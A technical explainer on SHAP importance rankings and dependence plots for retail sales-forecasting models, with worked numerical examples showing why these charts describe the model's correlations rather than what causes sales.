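# SHAP importance rankings and dependence plots for a sales-prediction model, and why they do not show what causes sales

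## Sales-prediction models and the two questions asked of them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a predictive model's output. It splits each forecast into parts, one for each input, that add up to the difference between that forecast and the model's average forecast. Retailers apply it to their sales-forecasting models. Analysts usually present the results in two charts. One ranks the inputs by importance, and the other is a scatter plot of one input's part of the forecast against that input's value. Both charts describe the model, but managers often read them as descriptions of the market, and so as a list of things to change to sell more. That reading can be badly wrong even when the model forecasts very well. The problem comes from what a sales model does, before anyone applies SHAP to it.

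### The table and the trees

Sales data usually come as one big table with a row for every product, store and week. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, put the public data of four retailers, among them Walmart and the Chicago chain Dominick's, into this shape, with a row per day where the source is daily. One column holds the units sold, which the model has to predict. The other columns are the features, meaning the model's inputs. Three rows from an invented shop:

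| Product | Store | Week | Price | Promotion | Advertising | Opening stock | Units sold last week | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 12 | 30 | €1.99 | no | €0 | 400 | 118 | 121 |
| Lemonade | 12 | 31 | €1.49 | yes | €300 | 520 | 121 | 240 |
| Lemonade | 12 | 32 | €1.99 | no | €0 | 310 | 240 | 96 |

Real tables have more columns. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the sales campaigns of the fashion site Zalando. The model's features include the last ten days of sales and stock, past page views, the article's brand and full price, the planned discount, and flags for holidays, vouchers and sales events. The retailer knows some of these in advance, such as holidays and the discount it plans to set, but it knows others, such as sales, only up to the day of the forecast. A forecast made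 eight weeks ahead can't use sales from the week just before the target week, so Iyer and Dabbeeru lag the past sales in their tree model by at least the forecast horizon.

Iyer and Dabbeeru call gradient-boosted decision trees "the proven method" for tables like this, though newer kinds of model now compete with them. Trees filled the top ranks of the M5 competition, a public contest to forecast Walmart's sales. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this largely to robust software, which let contestants spend their time on the features rather than the algorithm.

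A decision tree is a set of if-then rules. A tree for lemonade might first separate the rows with a price below €1.75 from the rest, then split the low-price rows into summer and winter, and so on until every row is in a final group, called a leaf. The forecast for a leaf is the average of the units sold in its training rows. To grow the tree, the software tries each possible cut-off for each feature, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

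The forecast therefore changes in steps rather than smoothly. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, lists poor extrapolation among the drawbacks of trees. For example, if the shop has never charged less than €1.49, a tree gives the same forecast for €0.99 as for €1.49.

One tree is usually too crude, so gradient boosting adds up many. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial of a widely used package, sets out the procedure. The forecast starts at zero. The software grows a first tree, freezes it, grows a second tree to correct the errors that remain, freezes that one too, and carries on, often for several hundred rounds. The finished forecast is a sum,

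ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where x stands for the features of a row, K for the number of trees, and f_k(x) for the leaf value that tree k assigns to the row. Each new tree has to lower a total with two components: the error on the training rows, and a penalty that grows with the number of leaves and the size of their values. A split that reduces the error by less than its penalty stays out. A feature thus earns its place by reducing forecast error, and no step of the procedure depends on whether the feature causes sales.

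Analysts then test the model on later weeks that were not used in training. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, for instance, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) train on the first 140 of 156 weeks of store data and test on the last 16. The split has to be chronological because a random one would put next week's sales into the training data for this week's forecast. Their error score is the sum of the absolute forecast errors divided by total units sold, so a score of 0.30 means the errors add up to 30% of unit sales.

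### Forecasting at a price and setting a price

A model that passes this test can forecast sales at the prices the retailer usually charges, but passing does not show that it can help choose a price. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) illustrates the difference with hotels. Suppose a hotel chain wants to estimate how full its competitors are and can see only their posted prices. It should guess high where prices are high, because hotels raise their prices as they fill up. Now suppose the chain wants to know how its own occupancy would change if it raised prices by 5% across the board. The data on prices and occupancy are the same, but nobody would expect the increase to fill more rooms.

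In symbols, the first question concerns

E[sales | price, x],

the average sales in past rows that had this price and these other features x. (E stands for the expected, or average, value, and the vertical bar means "given".) The second concerns

E[sales | do(price), x],

the average sales that would follow if somebody set the price to this value and left everything else alone. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Dablander, in *An introduction to Causal inference*, glosses Pearl's distinction as one between seeing and doing.

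The answers to the two questions can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hotel has 100 rooms. On half of all nights, a trade fair in town brings in guests, but the hotel's data have no column for trade fairs. The manager hears about the fairs from colleagues and sets prices accordingly.

| Kind of night | Rooms sold at €100 | Rooms sold at €150 | Share of nights priced at €150 |
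|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| Trade fair | 100 | 80 | 90% |

On either kind of night, the higher price reduces sales by 20 rooms. But the model's data include only prices and rooms sold. Nine in ten of the €100 nights are ordinary, so average sales at that price are 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 rooms. Nine in ten of the €150 nights are fair nights, so the average is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80 = 76 rooms. The best forecast from price alone is therefore 12 rooms higher at €150 than at €100.

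If the manager instead charged €100 every night, whether or not there was a fair, the hotel would sell 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 rooms on average. At €150 every night, it would sell 60. Both pairs of answers are correct, although the forecast answers rise from 64 to 76 as the price goes from €100 to €150, while the decision answers fall from 80 to 60.

Testing on later nights would not reveal the problem. As long as the manager keeps pricing the same way, average sales will stay at 64 and 76, and a forecaster who used the causal figures of 80 and 60 would be off by an average of 16 rooms at each price. An analyst who chose by test error would therefore pick 64 and 76, which are the wrong figures for setting prices. Another ten years of records would only make the estimates of 64 and 76 more precise. Athey points out that the assumptions behind a causal estimate often cannot be checked with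 any amount of data, and that when they fail, the estimate can be wrong in the same way in the training data and the test data.

Hong and colleagues write the mechanism as two equations, which in words are:

price = f(x, hidden demand)

sales = g(price, x, hidden demand) + noise

Hidden demand appears in both the price equation and the sales equation, so a past price carries information about demand that x does not contain. A forecasting model predicts better by using that information. The do() operation replaces the price equation with a chosen price and leaves hidden demand unchanged. The new price then carries no information about demand, so it is related to sales only through its effect on customers.

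If the hotel had recorded the trade fairs, there would be no gap. The fair would be one of the features in x, so the model could compare €100 and €150 separately for nights with and without a fair. Both comparisons would show 20 fewer rooms sold at €150.

Shops can have the opposite pattern. Hong and colleagues give the example of a retailer that discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand. Low prices then coincide with busy weeks, so a forecasting model attributes purchases to the discount even when the customers were coming anyway. The estimated price effect has the right direction but is too large.

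A finance department that wants next month's revenue under the usual pricing should still use the forecasts of 64 and 76, since none of this makes them defective. The problem arises when someone changes the price in the same model to predict what a new price would do to sales. Birr and colleagues write that their problem "enters the domain of causal inference" because Zalando needs to know demand at discounts it has yet to choose. They also constrain their model never to forecast lower demand at a higher discount. This rules out an effect with the wrong sign, as in the hotel example, but does not establish the size of the effect.

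### Drawing the causes

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables may affect which. Google's *Causal graph*, part of the documentation for software that estimates the effect of marketing on sales, explains that an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second and that the second does not affect the first. Leaving out an arrow is often a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect.

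A small graph for a chain with shops and a website might have these arrows:

- local demand → price
- local demand → sales
- price → sales
- local demand → cars in the car park
- advertising → site visits → sales

Local demand is a **confounder** of price and sales because it influences both. A heatwave increases lemonade sales and also leads the store manager to change the price. Price and sales are therefore connected by two paths in this graph, the direct arrow and the path through local demand. A forecasting model learns from the associations along both paths. If the manager changes the price for reasons unrelated to demand, the change affects sales only through the direct arrow. When the data contain no measure of local demand, as with the trade fairs, it is a hidden confounder.

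The number of cars in the car park is a **proxy**. It predicts sales because it rises with local demand, but it does not cause them. Asking the staff to park there would raise the forecast without increasing sales.

Site visits are a **mediator**, a step between advertising and sales. People see the advertisement, visit the site and then buy. Visits matter for sales, but part of their importance in the model may reflect the effect of the advertising that brought the visitors in.

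A forecaster can use all of these columns and judge them by test error alone. For someone estimating an effect, Google's rule is to control for every confounder, which means comparing only cases where the confounder is alike, and to leave out the mediators. Controlling for site visits, a mediator, would hide the effect that advertising has through them. An analyst cannot tell confounders from mediators using the table alone, because cars and site visits both rise with sales and a tree would split on either, so people who know how the business runs have to supply the causal arrows.

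### The two SHAP charts

The importance ranking is a bar chart with one bar per feature, longest at the top. A bar's length shows how far, on average, that feature moves the forecast away from the model's average forecast, in either direction. The dependence plot shows one feature at a time. Each dot is a row of the table, such as one product in one store in one week. Its horizontal position is the feature's value, such as a price of €1.49, and its height is the part of that row's forecast that SHAP assigns to the feature.

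SHAP makes visible the correlations that a sales-prediction model has picked up but does not make them causal, as Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues explain in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. If advertising has the longest bar, a manager may conclude that it is the most effective way to raise sales and deserves more money. If the dots for price slope downwards, the manager may treat them as a demand curve and read off how many more units a 10-cent cut would sell. The article calls such causal readings tempting and warns that they are often misleading.

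The hotel's dependence plot for price would show the dots at €150 above the dots at €100. The plot would accurately describe a good forecasting model. A manager who took it as advice would charge €150 every night and, on each ordinary night that used to cost €100, sell 40 rooms instead of 60.

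## How SHAP divides one sales forecast among the features

Both charts start from the same calculation, which divides a single forecast among the features. It uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group of players earns together, based on what each player adds. Here the players are the features, and the amount to share is the difference between the forecast and the baseline, which is the model's average forecast. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using the formula to explain a model's forecasts, in 2010. The idea spread after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a general framework based on it, called SHAP.

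### One forecast, worked in full

Take an invented model for one product:

units = 200 − 30·price + 60·promotion + 40·promotion·holiday

Promotion is 1 in weeks with a promotion and 0 in other weeks, and holiday is coded the same way. Each extra euro on the price lowers the forecast by 30 units. A promotion adds 60 units in an ordinary week and 100 in a holiday week, while a holiday without a promotion adds nothing. The last term is an interaction, which makes the amount a promotion adds depend on whether there is a holiday.

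The price is €3 in 25% of weeks, €4 in 50% and €5 in 25%. Promotions run in 25% of weeks and holidays fall in 20%. All three are independent, so promotions and holidays coincide in 5% of weeks. The baseline is therefore 200 − 30 × 4 + 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.05 = 97 units.

For a holiday week with a promotion and a price of €3, the forecast is 200 − 90 + 60 + 40 = 210 units. This is 113 units above the baseline of 97, and SHAP divides those 113 units among the features.

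It does this by treating some features as present, with their actual values for that week, and the others as absent, with the forecast averaged over the values they might have had. If only promotion is present, for example, the average forecast is 200 − 30 × 4 + 60 + 40 × 0.2 = 148. Write v(S) for the average forecast when the features in the set S are present. Three features give eight sets:

| Features present (S) | v(S) |
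|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Price | 127 |
| Promotion | 148 |
| Holiday | 105 |
| Price, promotion | 178 |
| Price, holiday | 135 |
| Promotion, holiday | 180 |
| All three | 210 |

Next, add the features one at a time and note how far each one moves the forecast. In the order price, promotion, holiday, the forecast goes from 97 to 127 to 178 to 210, so the steps are 30, 51 and 32. Other orders give other steps, because a promotion adds more once the model has the information that it is a holiday week. A SHAP value is the average step over all the orders:

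| Order | Price | Promotion | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, promotion, holiday | 30 | 51 | 32 |
| Price, holiday, promotion | 30 | 75 | 8 |
| Promotion, price, holiday | 30 | 51 | 32 |
| Promotion, holiday, price | 30 | 51 | 32 |
| Holiday, price, promotion | 30 | 75 | 8 |
| Holiday, promotion, price | 30 | 75 | 8 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **30** | **63** | **20** |

The baseline plus the three SHAP values equals the forecast: 97 + 30 + 63 + 20 = 210.

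SHAP assigns 63 units to the promotion, but this model's forecast for the week would fall by 100 units if the shop cancelled the promotion. The numbers differ because SHAP compares the week with an average week, which already includes a 25% chance of a promotion, and because it attributes part of the interaction between the promotion and the holiday to the holiday.

The same averaging can give a feature credit even when it doesn't change the forecast. For a holiday week at €4 with no promotion, the forecast is 80, and it would be 80 without the holiday too. The holiday's SHAP value is still +4, and the promotion's is −21. The holiday gets credit because the average includes cases with promotions, which the model predicts are more effective during holidays.

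### The formula and its axioms

The general formula for the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum Σ runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the number of features and |S| the number in the set. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. S ∪ {i} is the set S with feature i added, which makes the second bracket the step that i contributes when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

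With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature, and 1/3 when S holds two. For promotion, the formula gives 51/3 + 51/6 + 75/6 + 75/3 = 63, as before.

The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out for predictive models. For a given v, they amount to the following:

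- Efficiency: the values add up to the forecast minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, whose main addition is consistency. This means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, the feature's value must not fall. They argued that this made symmetry unnecessary, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample: adding the features in the same order for every forecast. In the example above, the order price, promotion, holiday would always give 30, 51 and 32. These values add up correctly and satisfy consistency, but they favour whichever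 feature comes later when an interaction is positive.

Values calculated in the fixed order would also pass the additivity check in the SHAP software package, which tests whether the baseline plus the SHAP values equals the model's output. The check can catch calculation errors, but it does not test whether the division is fair or whether the model's sales forecast is correct.

People seem to find the averaging natural, at least in a simple case. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer.

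For a linear model without interactions, the order makes no difference and the formula becomes much shorter:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's coefficient. Price enters the example in this way, so its value is −30 × (3 − 4) = 30. At €4, the average price, its value is zero, although price still matters to the model. Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the model's intercept as the starting point for these values, but the sum works only from the average forecast unless every feature averages zero.

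### What it means for a feature to be absent

So far, this section has treated the features as independent. A sales model needs a number in every column, so SHAP must replace an "absent" feature's value with another. In real sales data, promotions tend to coincide with low prices and holidays with high stock, so the SHAP values depend on whether the replacements preserve these relationships.

Interventional SHAP ignores the links between present and absent features. It takes a set of past rows, the background data, and overwrites the present features in each row with their values from the forecast under explanation. The absent features keep whatever values they had in the background row. The average of the model's forecasts for these mixed rows is

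v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where f is the model, x_S the actual values of the present features and X_rest the background values of the others.

Conditional SHAP averages only over rows that share the present values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For example, if the calculation includes the price of €1.49 but leaves out the promotion flag, the flag takes values typical of weeks at that price, which are mostly promotion weeks.

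The difference is clearest when two features always move together. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an abstract example that carries over easily to a shop. Suppose the shop sets up a special display whenever the price is €1.49 and never when it is €1.99, and each price applies in half of the weeks. The model uses only the price. It forecasts 160 units at €1.49 and 100 at €1.99, so the baseline is 130. For a week at €1.49 with a display, there are 30 units to divide:

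| | v(none) | v(price) | v(display) | v(both) | SHAP value of price | SHAP value of display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 130 | 160 | 130 | 160 | 30 | 0 |
| Conditional | 130 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 15 | 15 |

Overwriting the display flag doesn't change the model's forecast, so interventional SHAP assigns the flag nothing. Conditional SHAP gives it half the credit, because a display implies a price of €1.49 and is therefore as informative as the price itself. Neither result depends on whether customers respond to the price or to the display. Even if the display alone caused the extra sales, interventional SHAP would still assign all 30 units to price, because the model uses the price column and not the display flag.

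Decision trees also have a tree-path version, which follows the tree from the top. At a split on a present feature, it takes the branch that fits the row. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. This needs no background data because the tree already stores the row counts.

The tree-path version is quick, but it can give different explanations for trees that make identical forecasts, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) points out. Suppose a tree forecasts 200 units when the price is low and there is a promotion, and 100 units otherwise. Both conditions hold in 40% of weeks, neither holds in 40%, only the price is low in 10%, and there is only a promotion in 10%. For a week with both, the forecast is 60 units above the baseline of 140. If the tree splits on price first, the tree-path version gives 45 of those units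 to price and 15 to promotion. If it splits on promotion first, price gets 15 and promotion gets 45. Interventional and conditional SHAP both give 30 to each feature, whichever split comes first.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional average, assuming that the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which average is right.

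Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right definition, and that replacing it with better conditional averages is a mistake, because an explanation of a model should not credit a feature the model does not use. They tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and movement data from smartphones, and interventional SHAP came closer to the correct values. However, they defined the correct value for each feature as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the interventional answer for a linear model. The test therefore measures how much conditional values differ from these coefficient-based values, but does not show whether that difference is a flaw.

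Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version for a different reason. It can break the dummy axiom when the axiom is applied to the model itself, as the display flag shows. In their linear model of diabetes, which used only three of ten features, the other seven also got credit. Conditional SHAP is also fragile with sparse data. If no other row has the same price, the same stock or the same sales last week, each value alone identifies the row, and a naive calculation gives every feature an equal share regardless of the model. Analysts can avoid this by averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones, but then they have to decide what counts as similar.

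The interventional version also has a serious weakness, because its mixed rows may describe weeks that never happen, such as a half-price week with no promotion or a Christmas week with July's stock. The model still forecasts sales for these weeks, although it had no similar weeks in its training data. Jullum and colleagues consider this misleading when features depend strongly on each other, so they built their software around conditional SHAP.

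Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. In their first example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP.

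For the opposite case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The aim was to find those 40, regardless of which genes the model had picked from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of them than interventional SHAP when the model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from such a group and drop the rest. But a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes did about as well with interventional SHAP. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

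In the gene experiment, the simulated response depended only on genes in the table and random noise, so there was no hidden confounder like the hotel's trade fairs. Sales data lack this advantage, so the experiment does not show that conditional SHAP can find what drives sales.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favors the conditional version, on the grounds that the interventional one gives too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, yet Jullum and colleagues observe that almost all the available software computes the interventional one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), endorses neither version, but recommends that anyone who publishes such values state how they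 treated absent features and what they compared the forecast with.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how the choice of version affects users. It compared eight versions in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. No version was best on every technical measure. The explanations made participants more confident, but none of the versions improved their performance. Reviewing fraud cases is a different job from setting prices, but a SHAP chart could easily make a manager more confident without improving their decisions.

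Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever supplies SHAP values should also report how stable they are, how strongly the features interact, and which conclusions a reader may draw.

Chen and colleagues' distinction seems the most useful for a sales model. Interventional SHAP suits an analyst checking which columns the model uses, while conditional SHAP suits one who wants to know how informative a column is about the forecast, directly or through its links with other columns. Neither version is designed to estimate how a price change would affect sales.

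### An intervention on the model's inputs

The interventional average is computed by changing numbers in the model's input, not by setting a price in the market. The word "interventional" and the notation both obscure this, because Janzing and colleagues and Chen and colleagues write the average with the do() operator, which also stands for setting a price in the market. Janzing and colleagues explicitly separate the true features of an object from the values fed into the algorithm, and they make no assumption about how the true features affect one another.

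For the hotel with the trade fairs, the model forecasts 64 rooms at €100 and 76 at €150, each on half of the nights. The baseline is therefore 70, and the SHAP value of price is −6 at €100 and +6 at €150. These values are correct for the model, because changing the price input from 100 to 150 raises the forecast, even though charging more would lower the hotel's actual sales.

Switching to conditional SHAP would not show what causes sales, because the model has only one feature and all versions of SHAP therefore give the same values. Some variants use a causal graph, but they require causal knowledge that the sales table cannot provide.

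### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every set

The Shapley formula uses every subset of the features. Three features have eight subsets, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰, so calculating Shapley values directly is impractical for most sales models.

Lundberg and colleagues solved this for decision trees with an algorithm called TreeSHAP. In its tree-path form, it works as follows:

1. It handles each tree separately and adds up the results, which the linearity axiom allows.
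2. Within a tree, it looks at one leaf at a time. Only the features on the path to that leaf can affect whether a row gets there, so it ignores all the others.
3. For each feature on the path, it notes two numbers. One applies when the feature is present: 1 if the row meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The other applies when the feature is absent: the share of training rows that took this branch.
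4. On the way down, it keeps one running total for each possible set size instead of a list of sets. This is enough because the weight in the Shapley formula depends only on the size of the set. For a path with ten features, 11 totals replace 1,024 sets.
5. At the leaf, it takes each feature out of the totals in turn to find how much that feature changes the chance of arriving there. It multiplies the change by the leaf's forecast and adds the result to the feature's SHAP value.

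The small tree that checks the price first, then the promotion, has three leaves. Half of the training weeks have a low price, and 80% of those have a promotion. For a week with both, the SHAP value of price builds up like this:

| Leaf | Leaf's forecast | Change due to price | Average factor for promotion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price not low | 100 | 0 − 0.5 | Not on the path | −50 |
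| Low price, no promotion | 100 | 1 − 0.5 | (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1 | 5 |
| Low price, promotion | 200 | 1 − 0.5 | (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9 | 90 |

The contributions add up to 45, the figure given earlier.

Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. The number of steps is proportional to T × L × 2^M for the direct calculation and T × L × D² for TreeSHAP. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TreeSHAP takes roughly 10⁸ steps instead of 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues explained a forecast from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a later algorithm, Linear TreeShap, which reduces D² to D.

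Interventional SHAP takes longer to compute because the software has to compare each forecast with the background rows. In the SHAP package, the running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so explaining 100,000 forecasts against 1,000 rows involves 100 million comparisons. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes newer algorithms whose running time grows with the number of forecasts plus the number of background rows, which is 101,000 here.

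For models other than trees, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which evaluates a sample of the possible feature sets and estimates the SHAP values by weighted regression. It works with any model but is slower, and its values are approximate unless it covers every set.

Since version 0.47, the package's default setting for trees has been "auto", which computes interventional SHAP if the analyst supplies background data and uses the tree-path version otherwise. Two people can therefore get different SHAP values for the same forecast from the same model because only one of them supplied background data. XGBoost has the tree-path version built in, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025).

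### Choosing the background data

Even after settling on interventional SHAP, an analyst has to decide which rows to use as background. The choice sets the baseline, and with it the comparison that the SHAP values describe. Here is the 210-unit forecast again with four different backgrounds:

| Background data | Baseline | Price | Promotion | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 97 | 30 | 63 | 20 |
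| Promotion weeks only | 148 | 30 | 0 | 32 |
| Holiday weeks only | 105 | 30 | 75 | 0 |
| One ordinary week at €4 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

Each row describes the same model and adds up to 210. The promotion's SHAP value is zero when the week is compared with other promotion weeks, because every week in the comparison has a promotion. Price has a value of 30 in every row only because the average price is €4 in all four backgrounds. With a background of €3 weeks, its value would be zero.

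Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this freedom on purpose. In their loan example, the comparison keeps features that an applicant cannot change, such as age, at the applicant's own values, so that only the other features receive credit. A retailer cannot move a public holiday, so it may make sense to compare a holiday week only with other holiday weeks, which gives the promotion 75 units.

The number of rows also matters. The package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. However, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* reports that the package is limited to 100, so anyone who passes more should check how many it keeps. With 100 random weeks, the promotion's value in the example would typically be off by about 4 units, because the sample would contain slightly too many or too few promotions. An error of this size is tolerable for a value of 63 but could easily change the order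 of two features with similar values.

### When the model works in logarithms

Many sales models forecast the logarithm of sales. Some are trained on log sales directly. Others use a Poisson training objective, which suits counts, and their trees add up to the logarithm of expected sales. By default, the SHAP package explains the raw sum of the trees, which may differ from what the model's predict function returns, according to the SHAP documentation.

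The SHAP values then add up in logarithms and multiply in units:

forecast = e^baseline × e^φ₁ × e^φ₂ × … × e^φ_M

Suppose the baseline is 4.5 and the SHAP values are 0.2 for price, 0.5 for promotion and −0.1 for holiday. Together they add up to 5.1, so the forecast is e^5.1, or about 164 units. The promotion multiplies the forecast by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, an increase of 65%, not 50% or half a unit. Values close to zero can be read as approximate percentages, so 0.05 means an increase of about 5%.

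The promotion's 0.5 adds a different number of units depending on when it is applied. If it is applied first, to the baseline of e^4.5 ≈ 90 units, it adds 58 units. If it is applied last, after price and holiday, it raises the forecast from 99 to 164 units, an increase of 65.

The converted baseline is lower than the average forecast unless all forecasts are equal. If a model forecasts 10 units for one product and 1,000 for another, the average is 505 units, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. If the model forecasts log(1 + units), a common way to handle weeks of zero sales, the multiplication applies to units plus one.

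An analyst who needs SHAP values in units should convert the forecasts to units before running SHAP, for instance with Kernel SHAP. The resulting values add up to the forecast in units, but they can divide the forecast quite differently, because the conversion multiplies the features' effects and so makes them interact even where the logarithmic model has no interactions.

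## How SHAP values become an importance ranking

A SHAP value describes one feature in one forecast. With weekly forecasts for 100 products, a single year gives each feature 5,200 SHAP values, far too many to read one by one. The importance ranking reduces them to one score per feature, the mean absolute SHAP value:

Iⱼ = ( |φⱼ(1)| + |φⱼ(2)| + … + |φⱼ(n)| ) / n,

where φⱼ(r) is the SHAP value of feature j in row r, n is the number of rows, and the vertical bars drop the minus signs.

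In the three-feature model with price, promotion and holiday, the SHAP value of price is 30 in the €3 weeks, zero in the €4 weeks and −30 in the €5 weeks. Half of the weeks therefore have an absolute value of 30 and half have zero, which gives a score of 15. Promotion and holiday interact, so their values depend on each other:

| Kind of week | Share of weeks | SHAP value of promotion | SHAP value of holiday |
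|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and holiday | 5% | 63 | 20 |
| Promotion only | 20% | 48 | −5 |
| Holiday only | 15% | −21 | 4 |
| Neither | 60% | −16 | −1 |
| **Mean absolute value** | | **25.5** | **3.2** |

Averaging the absolute SHAP values for each feature ranks promotion first (25.5), followed by price (15) and holiday (3.2). The ranking uses absolute values because each feature's signed values would average to zero in this example.

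The scores are on the same scale as the SHAP values. If the model forecasts the logarithm of sales, converting the forecasts to units sold before computing SHAP values can change the feature ranking, because fast-selling products then count for more.

### The bar chart and the beeswarm chart

The bar chart of these scores has at most ten bars by default, according to SHAP's documentation page *bar plot*. Most of the features in a 40-column model are therefore missing unless the analyst raises the limit. The software can also draw separate bars for groups of rows. In the example, holiday scores 8 in promotion weeks and 1.6 in other weeks, a sign of the interaction that the overall score of 3.2 does not show.

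The bar chart doesn't show direction, so price gets the same bar whether high prices raise or lower the forecast. The beeswarm chart does show direction, because it plots every SHAP value. As SHAP's *beeswarm plot* explains, each feature has its own line, with one dot for each row of the data. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and dots pile up where many rows have similar values. Colour shows the feature's own value, usually from blue for low to red for high. By default, SHAP sorts the lines by mean absolute SHAP value, so the order matches the bar chart.

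For the example model, the price line has three piles of dots, with the red, high-price dots at −30 and the blue, low-price dots at +30. On the promotion line, the largest pile is at −16, with a much smaller one at −21. The promotion weeks form two more piles, at +48 and +63.

The colour is essential for reading such a chart. In *Optimising Hierarchical Demand Forecasting with Explainable AI*, Kuti-Kreszács forecast weekly sales of three food products in five Walmart stores. The previous week's sales ranked first, and their SHAP values were mostly negative. Kuti-Kreszács suggests that demand can drop after a strong week. That may be true, but a majority of negative values does not show it. In the example model, promotion has a negative value in 75% of weeks, although a promotion always raises the forecast. Most weeks have no promotion, which puts them slightly below the average. Past sales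 can produce the same pattern if a few very good weeks pull the average up.

### The rank depends on how much a feature varied

Suppose the price in the example is €2, €4 or €6, with the same probabilities that €3, €4 and €5 had before. The model is unchanged, and an extra euro still lowers its forecast by 30 units. But the SHAP values of price are now 60, 0 and −60, so its importance score doubles to 30 and it now ranks above promotion.

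Conversely, if the shop keeps the price between €3.90 and €4.10, and charges €4 in half of the weeks, price's score falls to 1.5 and it ranks last, behind holiday.

| Prices in the data | Effect of €1 on the forecast | Score of price | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.90, €4, €4.10 | −30 units | 1.5 | 3 |
| €3, €4, €5 | −30 units | 15 | 2 |
| €2, €4, €6 | −30 units | 30 | 1 |

Price can rank low because prices seldom moved, even if customers care about them. A low rank therefore does not show that a price rise would be harmless. A model trained on data with little price variation may also have learned nothing about how sales respond to price.

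For a yes-or-no feature, the score depends on how often the answer is yes. If promotions ran in 5% of weeks instead of 25%, the promotion score would drop from 25.5 to about 6.5. It would also be about 6.5 if promotions ran in 95% of weeks, because the average forecast would already include most of the promotion's effect. The score peaks at 34, when promotions run in half of the weeks. Retailers who compare the rankings of two regions are therefore partly comparing how often each region ran promotions.

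### Correlated features share credit or take it over

Suppose the shop's data contain the price twice, once from the shelf label and once from the till, and the two always agree. One model might use only the shelf price, with an effect of −30 units per euro. Another might use both, with an effect of −15 each, and make identical forecasts. Under interventional SHAP, the shelf price scores 15 and the till price zero in the first model, while each scores 7.5 in the second. If the effect were spread evenly over five identical price columns, each would score 3 and rank below holiday.

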